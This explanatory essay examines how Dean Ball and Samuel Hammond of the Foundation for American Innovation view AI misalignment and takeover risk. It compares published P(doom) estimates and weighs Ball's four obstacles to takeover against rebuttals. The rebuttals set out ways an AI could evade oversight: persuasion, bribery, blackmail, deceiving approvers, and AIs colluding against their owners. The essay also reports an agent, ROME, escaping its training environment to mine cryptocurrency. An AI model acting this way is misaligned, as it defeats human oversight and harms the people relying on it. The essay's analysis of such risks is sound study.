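# How far writers at the Foundation for American Innovation accept the risk of AI misalignment and loss of control

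## Who are these writers, and what are they being asked to accept?

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a technology policy think tank in Washington that is close to the technology wing of the American right. Its two best-known writers on artificial intelligence, Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball, expect AI to become very powerful, and they oppose most proposals to restrain it. Many people who share that expectation fear that advanced AI will escape human control and want governments to act before it does. It is hard to tell from Hammond and Ball's policy positions how much of that fear they share.

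### The think tank

FAI began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later Lincoln Network, and held events where technologists and Washington officials could meet. Graves and Johnson (2023) announced the present name in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*, explaining that the group had outgrown hosting events and now had a policy research team and another that built software. Annual revenue rose from about $5 million in 2024 to around $20 million in 2025, according to unaudited figures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI’s 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026), and AI is among its four largest programmes.

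The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) has no official position on AI. Under the "open voice" policy on its *About* page, FAI generally takes no positions as an institution, and staff may disagree with one another in public. Hammond's writing therefore represents his own views and not necessarily Ball's, and neither man's views are FAI's unless FAI adopts them.

The "tech right" is a loose group of investors, founders, officials and writers who combine right-of-centre politics with support for fast technological progress. A venture investor who backs Republicans because he wants quicker permits for data centres would be a typical member. In a quarterly letter, the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) recommended a magazine profile that described it as "shaping the tech right", and called the title suitable. The tech right is only one part of Donald Trump's coalition, and an uneasy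 one. In late 2025 the Daily Herald reported that tech regulation had split Trump's movement between populists who saw AI as a threat to American jobs and the president's tech donors.

FAI's ties to the administration are mostly through people. Michael Kratsios, who became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in early 2025, had sat on FAI's board, and Graves organised a letter to the Senate supporting him, as the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) told its supporters. Hammond and a colleague submitted comments when the government asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and Ball then drafted much of the plan. The Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a profile by a watchdog group hostile to such ties, names other FAI alumni at the National Security Council, the State Department and the federal centre for AI standards.

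None of this means that FAI ran the policy. Fortune (2025) traced the agenda to the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named the investors David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan as its key architects. By June 2026, Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave. Ball has also criticized the administration despite his closeness to it. In April 2026, on WBUR's *Why America isn't ready for the AI revolution* (2026), he attacked its strong-arming of technology companies as a threat to the nation's foundations.

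### Who pays for the AI work

The public record covers only part of FAI's funding. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a long-standing programme on catastrophic AI risk, recommended $552,500 for FAI in June 2023, for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety". It later recommended another $423,500 for the same work as an "exit grant", for a total of $976,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also lists $777,000 for FAI from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much work on catastrophic AI risk. The money was for general support and not earmarked for AI, and the fund warned that some recommendations might never become grants. The same round listed $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders want to stop the race to superintelligence.

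Companies and venture capital firms supplied 31 percent of FAI's 2025 funding, foundations and nonprofits 56 percent, and individuals 13 percent. FAI's list of corporate supporters and event sponsors includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the venture firm a16z, but doesn't give amounts or purposes. Since FAI takes money both from people who fear advanced AI and from companies that build it, readers can't infer Hammond's or Ball's opinions from the donor list.

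### Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball

Hammond is FAI's chief economist and directs its AI policy work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* (2026) lists his earlier positions: economist for the Canadian government, graduate fellow at the Mercatus Center (a research centre at George Mason University), and director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He joined FAI as senior economist when it was still called Lincoln Network.

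In *The Narrow Path*, a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about technology's harms, Hammond called himself a "techno-realist" and a former hardcore libertarian. He said he changed his mind when he learned that property rights and the rule of law developed partly because states became stronger, and that states became stronger partly because of technologies such as the printing press. He expects AI to force institutional change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution's, but in much less time. He also thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) is "quite near".

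Hammond has professional ties to people who study the danger. MATS's *Samuel Hammond* page lists him as a mentor in its training programme for AI safety researchers. In early 2025 he shared a conference panel, "How To Make AGI Not Kill Everyone", with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AGI will kill everyone.

Ball worked on state and local policy at the Manhattan Institute and the Hoover Institution before he began writing about AI as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, which now lists him as a former fellow (*Dean W. Ball*). He also writes a newsletter, Hyperdimensional. By early 2025 he was also a non-resident fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). He worked in the White House science office from April to August 2025 and was, according to his *Biography*, the "primary staff drafter" of the AI Action Plan, which the White House released on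 23 July. FAI's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) announced his return on 11 August. On 18 June 2026, he told a reporter for Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that he would lead a new team at OpenAI, Strategic Futures.

In *That Untravell'd World*, Dean Ball wrote that he would start at OpenAI on 6 July and stay at FAI as a Nonresident Senior Fellow. Graves and Bodach (2026) confirmed this for FAI the same day in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*. A copy of his biography from late August 2026 still lists him as a Senior Fellow at FAI and does not mention OpenAI, but it is out of date on both his employer and his rank.

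### Why the date of a statement matters

Ball has spoken about AI as an outside scholar, as a White House official, as an outside scholar again, and then as an employee of OpenAI, which builds the systems in question. He says he fits his tone to his role and wrote differently in government than after it. By his account, nobody at OpenAI approves his newsletter, his posts or his forthcoming book, and he may publicly disagree with the company's positions. But he expects no stark disagreement, and he may have to keep silent about litigation, unreleased products and other confidential plans. His team's remit includes catastrophic risk. A reassuring remark from him in August 2026 therefore needs more checking than the same remark in 2024, when he had no stake in OpenAI's reputation, though his job doesn't make the remark false.

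The technology has also changed. Page (2026), in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*, reports Anthropic's statement that a model it gave to a limited number of companies in April 2026 had found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A writer who called AI hacking speculative in 2024 did not have this evidence, so his view may have been reasonable then but may be wrong now. It is unfair to present old statements as current views, whether they come from him or from someone who sounded frightened in 2023 and has since calmed down.

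### The terms

People in this debate often misunderstand one another because they use the same words for different things. The comparisons in the right-hand column are invented.

| Term | Meaning | An everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and misalignment | An AI system is aligned when it pursues the goals its makers intend, and misaligned when it pursues others. | A shop wants its complaints solved and rewards staff for closing them. One clerk learns to close them unsolved. |
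| Deceptive system | An AI system that hides its goals or abilities from the people who train, test or use it. | A driver keeps to the speed limit only while the examiner is in the car. |
| Power-seeking | Acquiring resources, access or influence beyond what the assigned task needs. | A house-sitter who came to water the plants copies the keys and gets the bank password. |
| Superintelligence | AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. | A chess program beats every grandmaster. Imagine the same margin in law, medicine, engineering and persuasion. |
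| Loss of control | A state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that matter. | The brakes and the ignition switch of a moving lorry both stop working. |
| AI takeover | Loss of control in which AI systems themselves seize decisive power, suddenly or by stages. | A hired manager changes the locks, moves the accounts into his own name and dismisses the owner. |
| Gradual loss of control | People's influence over the economy, the state and culture shrinks as AI takes over their work, without any system rebelling. | A family leaves every decision to an honest accountant until none of them can read the books. |
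| P(doom) | A person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. | "A 30 percent chance of rain" means little until one knows the town and the day. |

A gradual loss of control is easy to confuse with a takeover, because a takeover can also happen in stages. In a takeover, AI systems take power against their owners' wishes. In a gradual loss of control, people hand power over to the systems, and each step may look sensible to the person who makes it.

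Misuse is also separate from misalignment. A chatbot that gives a terrorist a virus recipe is aligned in the narrow sense that it does what its user asks. A writer can worry a great deal about misuse and still dismiss the idea of an AI with its own plans, so his alarm about AI in general doesn't prove that he accepts the risk of misalignment.

### The five claims

The case for treating AI takeover as an urgent problem has five parts:

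1. Superintelligence is likely soon.
2. AI can acquire unintended goals.
3. It may deceive or seek power.
4. It could succeed in taking control.
5. The danger justifies preventive action now.

Plenty of people accept part of the list. Ruth, an invented example, runs computer security for a chain of hospitals. She puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 80 percent. If it arrives, she sees a 90 percent chance that some such system will acquire goals nobody intended, since she has watched much simpler software pursue the wrong goal. If that happens, she sees a 70 percent chance that the system will lie about it or collect access it was never meant to have. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.5. Few people would call Ruth complacent, since she thinks it as likely as not that within ten years a superintelligent system with the wrong goals will deceive people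 or grab for power.

But she gives that system only a 2 percent chance of taking control. In her experience, intruders often get in but then get caught, because their activity is detectable, because no single account gives access to everything, and because defenders will have powerful AI too. That brings her probability of a takeover down to about 1 percent. A colleague who shares all her other numbers but puts the last one at 50 percent ends up at 25 percent. They agree about how AI systems will behave but disagree about how well the rest of the world will withstand them, so no laboratory demonstration of a lying model will settle their disagreement.

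Ruth also opposes any new law, and here her 1 percent doesn't do the work by itself. People insure their houses against smaller risks. A preventive measure is worth taking when the harm it can be expected to avert is greater than what it costs:

(reduction in probability) × (size of the loss) > (cost of the measure)

A law that halved Ruth's 1 percent risk would remove half a percentage point, which is a lot if everyone's future is at stake. To oppose the law, she needs a further argument, such as that it would barely change the odds, or that it would create a danger of its own by delaying the defensive tools her hospitals depend on. She also has to consider failed attempts to take control, because an AI system that never came close to ruling the world could still shut down her intensive care units while trying.

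Her colleague who puts the risk at 25 percent could oppose the same law without contradicting himself, if he thinks another country would build the system anyway. So a writer's position on regulation and his beliefs about AI risk are poor evidence of each other.

Some claims in the list are also easy to agree with because they use verbs such as "can acquire", "may deceive" and "could succeed", and almost anything can happen. Ruth, who puts the chance at 2 percent, strictly accepts that a takeover could succeed, but it would be unreasonable to count her as a believer. In practice, rejecting such a claim means thinking it too unlikely to plan around, and writers seldom say how unlikely that is.

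## What probabilities have they given for an AI takeover?

Dean Ball seems to be the only person at FAI who has publicly given a probability of an AI takeover. He put it at under 1 percent, "0.01% or something like that", in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate on whether to ban superintelligence. His opponent, Max Tegmark, is an MIT professor and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had just published a statement calling for such a ban. Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates, released the episode on 21 November 2025, about three months after Ball returned to FAI from the White House.

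### What the 0.01 percent covers

Shapira asked Ball for his P(doom), assuming governments let AI develop without further regulation. He meant the chance of ending up with a runaway superintelligence that nobody could bring back under control. He did not mention deaths or set a deadline.

Ball asked whether doom meant human extinction. Shapira said it meant extinction or something on that scale, such as half of humanity dying and the rest going back to living in caves. Tegmark asked whether a permanent *1984*, a tyranny that nobody could ever end, would also count, but neither man answered. Ball instead gave his probability that AI systems would take control of the world and kill large numbers of people.

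Ball's 0.01 percent estimate is for a deadly takeover. He has given no probability for a takeover in which AI systems seize power but leave nearly everyone alive. Right after giving the estimate, he said that other very bad outcomes seemed far more plausible to him and that he worked on them a lot. Later in the debate, he named tyranny as his main nightmare.

Ball's figure is also imprecise. He said "under 1 percent" and "0.01 percent" together, though the two can differ by a factor of a hundred. A few minutes later Shapira repeated the figure as 0.1 percent, ten times too high, and Ball, who was still there, didn't correct him. Shapira used 0.1 percent again in his closing recap. Ball described no calculation behind his number, so it is probably best read as a forceful way of saying "very unlikely".

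Ball also imagined a law that made the Supreme Court vote in public on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world. He said he wouldn't worry about the result, because he expected a vote of 0–9. But a justice who put the chance at 10 percent would also vote no, since 10 percent isn't "likely", so a unanimous vote is compatible with a risk a thousand times larger than the one Ball had just stated.

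### Combining it with his forecast of superintelligence

Ball gives a low number even though he thinks superintelligence is likely within 20 years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on catastrophic risks, he put the chance at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". Wiblin, the interviewer, dates the recording to 24 September 2025, two months before the debate appeared.

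Ball must have meant general superintelligence, because he said that narrow kinds already exist, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He expected a general system, one that reliably beats people at all intellectual work, in five to ten years or a little longer. He said he doubted the "almost godlike" version that can do anything it can imagine. In the same interview, he called the risk of a model going rogue and turning on humanity low but not zero, and gave no figure.

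He made a more concrete guess in the debate. He thought that by roughly 2030 there would be a system that had largely solved mathematics, was speeding up research in many sciences and in AI itself, and was better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He thought this system wouldn't pose the dangers Tegmark feared.

The two probabilities together put a ceiling on how dangerous Ball can think superintelligence is. Picture 10,000 possible futures. On his lower figure of 80 percent, 8,000 of them contain superintelligence within 20 years. On his takeover figure, one of the 10,000 contains a deadly takeover. If that one future is among the 8,000, the risk given superintelligence is 1 in 8,000. If it lies elsewhere, because the takeover comes later or comes from a weaker system, the risk is lower still. In symbols:

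P(takeover | superintelligence) ≤ P(takeover) ÷ P(superintelligence) = 0.0001 ÷ 0.8 = 1 in 8,000

With 90 percent in place of 80, the ceiling is 1 in 9,000.

This arithmetic needs four assumptions:

- Ball held both views at the same time.
- He meant the same thing by superintelligence in both conversations.
- His takeover figure, which had no deadline, covers at least the next 20 years.
- He meant 0.01 percent literally.

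The last assumption is the weakest. If he only meant "a bit under 1 percent", the ceiling rises to about 1 in 80. Even then, he expects a superintelligence to arrive and is almost certain that it won't carry out a deadly takeover. He is therefore sceptical about what such a system could do once it exists, mainly because he believes intelligence alone can't supply the capital, experiments and hidden knowledge that a takeover would require.

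### Later statements, and Samuel Hammond

Ball doesn't seem to have given a new figure since the debate, either at FAI or after his move to OpenAI. The closest is a verbal estimate in *2023*, an essay he published in 2026 and named after the year he formed his views. In it, he calls existential risk from AI "highly unlikely" and strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within a decade. He expressed the same two beliefs in the debate, with figures. In the essay he also doubts that AI could "eradicate or enslave" humanity, which extends his doubt to a takeover that leaves people alive.

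Neither Samuel Hammond nor FAI's other writers appear to have published a probability of an AI takeover, though a remark on a podcast or on social media is easy to miss. Hammond's statement that artificial general intelligence is "quite near" is about timing. The Center for Humane Technology's introduction to its interview with him described a narrow path between centralised control and uncontrollable chaos, but that is the Center's wording, and "narrow" can't be turned into a percentage.

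### Figures from outside FAI

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists his estimate alongside older ones from Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI.

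Two months later Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, gave several figures at a lecture. They appear in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Person | Figure | Event | Period and conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Under 1%, "0.01% or something like that" | AI takes control of the world and kills large numbers of people | No deadline; no added regulation | Shapira |
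| Max Tegmark | Over 90% | People lose control of superintelligence | No deadline; nothing like a drug regulator for AI | Shapira |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None stated | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Apparently human extinction | None stated | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | Axios |
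| Paul Christiano | About 10% | AI takeover | Next year | Constantin |
| Paul Christiano | Maybe 20% | Misalignment leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | Within a year | Wilkins |
| Paul Christiano | "A coin flip" | AI takeover | If developers take the fastest and easiest route | Wilkins |

Ball's 0.1 percent and Tegmark's 90 percent, which Shapira presented as the two sides of the debate, are estimates of different things. Tegmark was estimating the chance of losing control, whether or not anyone dies. He also assumed that companies could legally release a superintelligence and worry about lawsuits afterwards. He doesn't expect that to happen, and he called himself quite optimistic, partly because he thinks the Chinese government would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. His overall estimate must therefore be lower than 90 percent, though he didn't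 say by how much.

Tegmark cited a calculation from his work with three MIT students on recursive scalable oversight, a plan in which AI systems supervise slightly stronger AI systems in a chain. He said control failed 92 percent of the time in their most optimistic scenario. The calculation models one method of control, and how far the result applies to real systems depends on the model's assumptions.

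Hubinger's estimate is easier to compare with Ball's. It covers AI killing every human within only ten years, an even more extreme event than the one Ball chose, yet his figure is at least a thousand times higher. Some of that risk might come from people misusing AI, but he tied his worry to the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, adds that he called the risk from existing models "low". He could therefore agree with Ball about every model that existed in September 2026 and still disagree completely about the next few.

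Ball and Amodei may disagree less than it appears. Amodei's 25 percent is for things going "really, really badly", which could include a dictatorship, a man-made plague or mass unemployment, while Ball's 0.01 percent is for a takeover. A person could accept both estimates without contradiction, and Ball himself thinks some very bad outcomes are much more likely than a takeover.

Christiano's three figures range from 10 to 50 percent, depending on the event and the policy he assumes. He also sits on the board of OpenAI, which now employs Ball. Christiano's estimate of the risk of takeover in a single year is about a thousand times higher than the one Ball gave for all time.

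### Do the numbers mean anything?

Some critics say nobody should quote such figures. The Center for Data Innovation's September 2026 paper *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* argues that Hubinger's 10 percent has no empirical basis because no AI system has ever tried to exterminate humanity, so there is no record for estimating how often it happens. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues what its title states, but grants that by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late.

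This is a good objection, but it applies to Ball's figure as much as to Hubinger's. There is no record from which to calculate 0.01 percent either, and a very low probability is a strong claim that needs its own support.

The Center for Data Innovation also breaks the extinction scenario into five steps. AI must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain enough autonomy and resources, escape detection and containment, and then overcome every remaining obstacle. If the first step has Ball's 80 percent probability, the other four must average about 11 percent each, given that the earlier steps have happened, for the total to be 0.01 percent. Doubling each of those four to 21 percent raises the total sixteenfold, to about 0.16 percent. Modest changes in the estimates for each step therefore produce large changes in the total, which is one reason informed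 people give such different probabilities.

Another response is to stop asking for a single number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a method called Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the weight of evidence in favour of a claim, and plausibility is whatever the evidence against it hasn't ruled out. Suppose someone thinks that 5 percent of the weight favours a takeover, 60 percent counts against it and the remaining 35 percent is ignorance. Her belief is 5 percent and her plausibility is 40 percent. To give an ordinary P(doom), she would have to divide the 35 percent between the two sides, and the result wouldn't show how much she didn't know. Ball's "under 1 percent, 0.01 percent or something like that" looks more like a range than a point, though even the top of his range is low.

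### What one chance in 10,000 would mean for policy

Shapira concluded that the two men's policies were "totally downstream" of their probabilities. But even if Ball's probability is exactly right, it doesn't determine which policy is best.

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 0.01 percent chance that all of them die amounts to 820,000 expected deaths. If the catastrophe killed half of them, as in Shapira's milder version of doom, the figure would be 410,000. Expected deaths are an average over possible futures. Billions of people would die in one of every 10,000 futures, and nobody would die this way in the others. These totals leave out everyone who would have been born later.

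A regulation that halved the risk of the worst case would prevent 410,000 expected deaths, but it might also delay useful technology. Tegmark, who favours regulation, said in the debate that self-driving cars could soon save more than a million lives a year. By that estimate, a regulation that delayed the cars by six months would lead to at least 500,000 deaths and do more harm than good. If it didn't affect them, it would be well worth having. At 0.01 percent, whether the regulation is worthwhile depends on its side effects, which are the main subject of Ball's case against a ban.

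At Hubinger's 10 percent, halving the risk would prevent 410 million expected deaths, about as many as the cars would prevent in four centuries. Few side effects could outweigh that. Even at 1 percent, the top of Ball's range, the regulation would prevent 41 million expected deaths. Ball passed over the difference between "under 1 percent" and "0.01 percent" in a few words, but it is large enough to reverse the decision.

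Tegmark offered nuclear power as a standard for tolerable risk. He said that a reactor's builder must show that the chance of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 a year. Ball's 0.01 percent, spread evenly over 20 years, is one in 200,000 a year, or one-twentieth of that limit. But a meltdown doesn't kill half of humanity, and people reasonably demand a lower probability for a larger disaster.

Ball told Wiblin that one can reasonably doubt whether markets, insurance and liability deal efficiently with catastrophes of very low probability, and that these are the risks government is best placed to address. In the debate, he granted that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't help if everyone is dead.

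## Why does Dean Ball think a misaligned superintelligence would fail to take over?

Ball's probability is very low mainly because he disputes the fourth of the five claims, that an AI could succeed in taking control. In *2023*, he says that a misaligned superintelligence would fail to take over the world even if it wanted to and neither its developer nor any government had put AI-specific safeguards in its way. He does not rely there on other sceptics' arguments that superintelligence is far away or that engineers will keep it obedient.

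Ball thinks a misaligned superintelligence would fail to take over because intelligence is "neither omniscience nor omnipotence". It would need money, secret or unwritten knowledge, and a way past the people whose job is to check things. It would also have to deal with systems that nobody can predict. Ball doubts that it could do all of this just by thinking harder.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a superintelligence that designs a genetic sequence, uses it to start building molecular machines, and takes over the world with them. Ball writes that he too would support a ban on AI development if he thought an AI could go from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to complete mastery almost instantly. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about whether anyone could build such an AI than about what a government should do about it.

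### Intelligence without knowledge

Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data. If two people study the same data, the more intelligent one finds a pattern that fits better, or finds it sooner. Language models still do badly by this measure, because they need far more examples than a person does to learn the same skill. Ball's argument doesn't depend on this remaining true, since he knows of no law of physics that would stop models from catching up.

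Ball relies on the difference between intelligence and knowledge. He assumes that Aristotle was more intelligent than he is, but is confident he would beat Aristotle in a biology exam. He then imagines a baby, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, who is certain to grow up with an IQ of 300, 500 or even 1,000. Ball doubts that this child would invent all of modern science in a few decades, because it would have no microscopes, no particle accelerators and no record of anyone else's experiments.

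For the same reason, he rejects Yudkowsky's comparison of people facing a superintelligence to an 11th-century army fighting a 21st-century one. The modern army would win with aircraft and radios, which no medieval genius could have produced by thought alone.

The blogger alont answers Ball's essay point by point in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*. The blogger agrees that Aristotle's pupil would fail but thinks the pupil is a poor model of an AI, because an AI starts with much of what humanity has written down. Some discoveries come from combining facts that different specialists already know. Google's method of ranking web pages, for instance, applied an old idea from library science about academic citations. An AI that had read everything could search for such connections deliberately.

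To show the scale, alont imagines the rest of the world frozen while an AI makes 10,000 copies of itself, each thinking ten times as fast as a person:

10,000 copies × 10 times human speed × 1 day = 100,000 days, or about 274 years

This is a good reply to the story about Aristotle, but the total thinking time is misleading because no single copy thinks for longer than the equivalent of ten days. Unless the copies can build on one another's results, the AI can only do many short pieces of work. The copies also can't run experiments in a frozen world. They might make enormous progress in mathematics or software, but they couldn't find out what a new drug does to a human liver.

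### Why thinking can't replace waiting

Ball next considers prediction. Some processes can be predicted without working through every step. For example, an astronomer can use the laws of motion to calculate where Mars will be in a hundred years without following it day by day.

Other processes seem to have no shortcut, so one has to run them to learn how they end. In one example, a fixed rule turns a row of black and white squares into a new row, setting each square's colour from its previous colour and those of its two neighbours. For some rules, nobody knows a formula that gives the millionth row without working through the rows before it. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this lack of a shortcut "computational irreducibility".

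Ball gives the example of a dry planet with mountain ranges that is about to get an atmosphere and rain. Someone shows a superintelligence the map and asks exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years. Ball believes no computation could produce the answer before the water has taken its course, so even the superintelligence would have to wait the 50 years.

He thinks that cells, ecosystems and economies often have the same property, though he grants that it doesn't come up in every interaction with a complex system. People learn about such systems mostly by trying things, such as running a biology experiment or opening a business, and this takes time and money that intelligence can't replace. This is why he has promoted automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments at once.

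Ball had made a similar point in early 2024 in *Let's Talk About AI "X-Risk"*, the first full essay of his newsletter. He compared the world with the board game Go, which computers already play far better than people. A Go player sees the whole board and the rules never change, whereas someone trying to conquer the world sees only part of the board, and other people keep changing the rules.

The obvious objection is that an AI could take over without exact predictions. Somebody choosing a site for a port on Ball's planet needs only a rough idea of where the sea will be, which is easy to predict because water runs downhill. Ball deliberately excludes rough answers from his question, which makes the task much harder than most practical tasks. A reader raised this objection in a reply beneath Ball's essay, pointing out that the takeover in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress,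 depends on ordinary politics, factory building and biological weapons. alont likewise argues that an AI only has to handle complexity better than people do.

The objection is right about the rivers. Generals and revolutionaries can't predict a war or an uprising in detail, yet some of them win. Irreducibility also keeps the defenders from seeing what is coming. It does make a takeover very unlikely if it depends on a long secret plan working perfectly the first time. An AI that has to learn by trial and error will make errors, and people may notice them. But noticing them protects people only if they understand what they have noticed and can still act.

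### Money, secrets and overseers

The need for capital is probably the weakest of Ball's four obstacles. The blogger alont cites ROME, an AI agent built by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. According to alont, ROME escaped its restricted environment during training in March 2026, found idle processors and used them to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Another agent, Truth Terminal, acquired more than a million dollars in cryptocurrency by promoting a digital token on social media.

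These sums are small for an AI trying to take over the world. A million dollars would rent some computers and pay some couriers, but an advanced chip factory costs tens of billions. How much a lack of capital would hinder the AI therefore depends on its plan. But Ball himself told 80,000 Hours that a power-seeking AI would probably create "enormous amounts of economic value", and if he is right, it would hardly be short of money.

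Ball makes a better case about hidden knowledge, using the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Some of what TSMC knows is secret, and Ball says publishing it would break Taiwanese law. Some of it isn't written down, and no single employee has all of it. One engineer may know from experience how to adjust a machine, and another may know which supplier's chemicals cause trouble. TSMC can make its chips because these people work together.

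Ball takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that a central planner can't run an economy well because the knowledge needed is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns local and temporary conditions, and the people who have it often can't put it into words. In his 2024 essay, Ball wrote that superintelligence wouldn't solve this problem.

alont replies that spies and thieves get hold of secrets all the time. An AI could break into computers, bribe or blackmail staff, set up front companies, or piece together a process from patents and job advertisements. At least eight Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. TSMC has had thieves too. In 2025 nine of its engineers were caught after they had taken more than 1,000 photographs of confidential diagrams for its newest chips.

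This deals with the secrets but not the unwritten knowledge, because an engineer's experience can't be photographed. The blogger grants Ball that point. Still, an AI that wants TSMC's chips could buy them, as everyone else does. It would need to make its own only if it meant to get rid of the people who make them, or if they refused to sell. The reader who replied to Ball accepts that a takeover is unlikely while AI can't do such work, because the AI couldn't survive without people. But the reader adds that people already build the machines that print advanced chips, so the work needs far less foresight than Ball's river problem. Apprentices gain unwritten knowledge by working beside people who have it, and AI systems working inside the company might gain it the same way.

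The last obstacle is human oversight. Banks question large transfers, and laboratory suppliers check who is ordering pathogens. In 2024 Ball argued that to harm people physically, an AI would need weapons or viruses and the materials to make them, and that people would notice it gathering them. They could then destroy the data centres it ran on, and they would have their own AI systems to fight it with.

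alont thinks people wouldn't notice. They might not know they were dealing with an AI, and it could hold thousands of persuasive conversations at once, each adapted to its listener. The blogger compares Ball's hope to keeping a prisoner who is smarter than every guard, warden and security consultant combined.

Real prisons hold people who are cleverer than their guards, because arguing doesn't open a locked door. But many of the checks in an economy consist of a busy person who reads a request and approves it, and a good enough liar can get past that person. If an AI needs a thousand approvals, it must deceive a thousand people without any of them raising the alarm, which is much harder than deceiving one. Deceiving them all is easier if they use the same AI assistant to check the requests.

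Ball's hope of fighting AI with AI has the same weakness, because it depends on the defending systems staying on their owners' side. Systems trained in similar ways might share the attacker's fault, be fooled by the attacker, or cooperate with it. Ball acknowledged in 2024 how much he relies on there being many AI systems with many different owners. The only remotely plausible doom scenario he could imagine was that a central institution would keep AI research to itself, shielded from market pressure, leaving everyone else without powerful AI to fight back.

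### How much the four obstacles add up to

Ball says his confidence comes from the combination of the obstacles, so showing that an AI could overcome one of them doesn't refute him. He has published no calculation like the following illustration, which uses invented 10 percent figures to show how much the result depends on whether the obstacles are independent.

If an AI that attempts a takeover has a 10 percent chance of getting past each of the four obstacles, and getting past one doesn't change its chances with the others, it has a 0.01 percent chance of getting past all four. This happens to match Ball's own figure. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

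| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The four obstacles are independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01% |
| An AI that gets past the first has a 50% chance at each of the rest | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 1.25% |
| One ability gets an AI past all four | 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 10% |
| A thousand AIs make independent attempts, each with a 0.01% chance | 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ | 9.5% |

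The third row describes something like extraordinary persuasiveness. An AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could get money from investors, secrets from engineers and approval from supervisors. It would still have trouble predicting an epidemic, but it could persuade epidemiologists to help. Because the same talent helps at every stage, an AI that gets past the first obstacle is more likely to get past the others. Multiplying the four probabilities as if they were independent therefore underestimates its chance of getting past all four. Ball doesn't say how closely related he thinks the obstacles are.

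The fourth row needs more caution because real attempts wouldn't be independent. If they all fail for the same lasting reason, such as outsiders being unable to reproduce what TSMC knows, a thousand attempts are hardly better than one. People also learn from failures. In the debate Shapira hosted, Ball said that society adapts, and that forecasters go wrong when they treat AI as a meteor hitting a world that stands still. He thought someone shown today's AI tools five years earlier would have predicted the end of elections and software engineering.

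That is a reasonable reply to the fourth row, but the attackers would improve too. Later systems would be more capable and might read about how the earlier ones failed. Ball also meant his 0.01 percent to cover every takeover attempt by any AI, ever. If there are a thousand independent attempts, each can have only about a one in ten million chance of succeeding for the total to stay that low.

### Could people destroy humanity, on this argument?

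Ball's four obstacles apply to people too. A government that wanted to wipe out humanity would need capital, couldn't predict the results of its actions, wouldn't know its enemies' secrets, and would have to get past its own officials. Yet a few governments have assembled enough nuclear weapons to kill a large share of humanity, so the obstacles clearly don't make such a catastrophe almost impossible.

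A defender of Ball could answer that those governments needed decades, vast budgets and hundreds of thousands of willing workers, and that a rogue AI would start with none of these. This is fair, but it supports a more modest argument, that a takeover would be slow and depend on human help. Whether the takeover failed would then depend mainly on whether the AI could get enough time and help.

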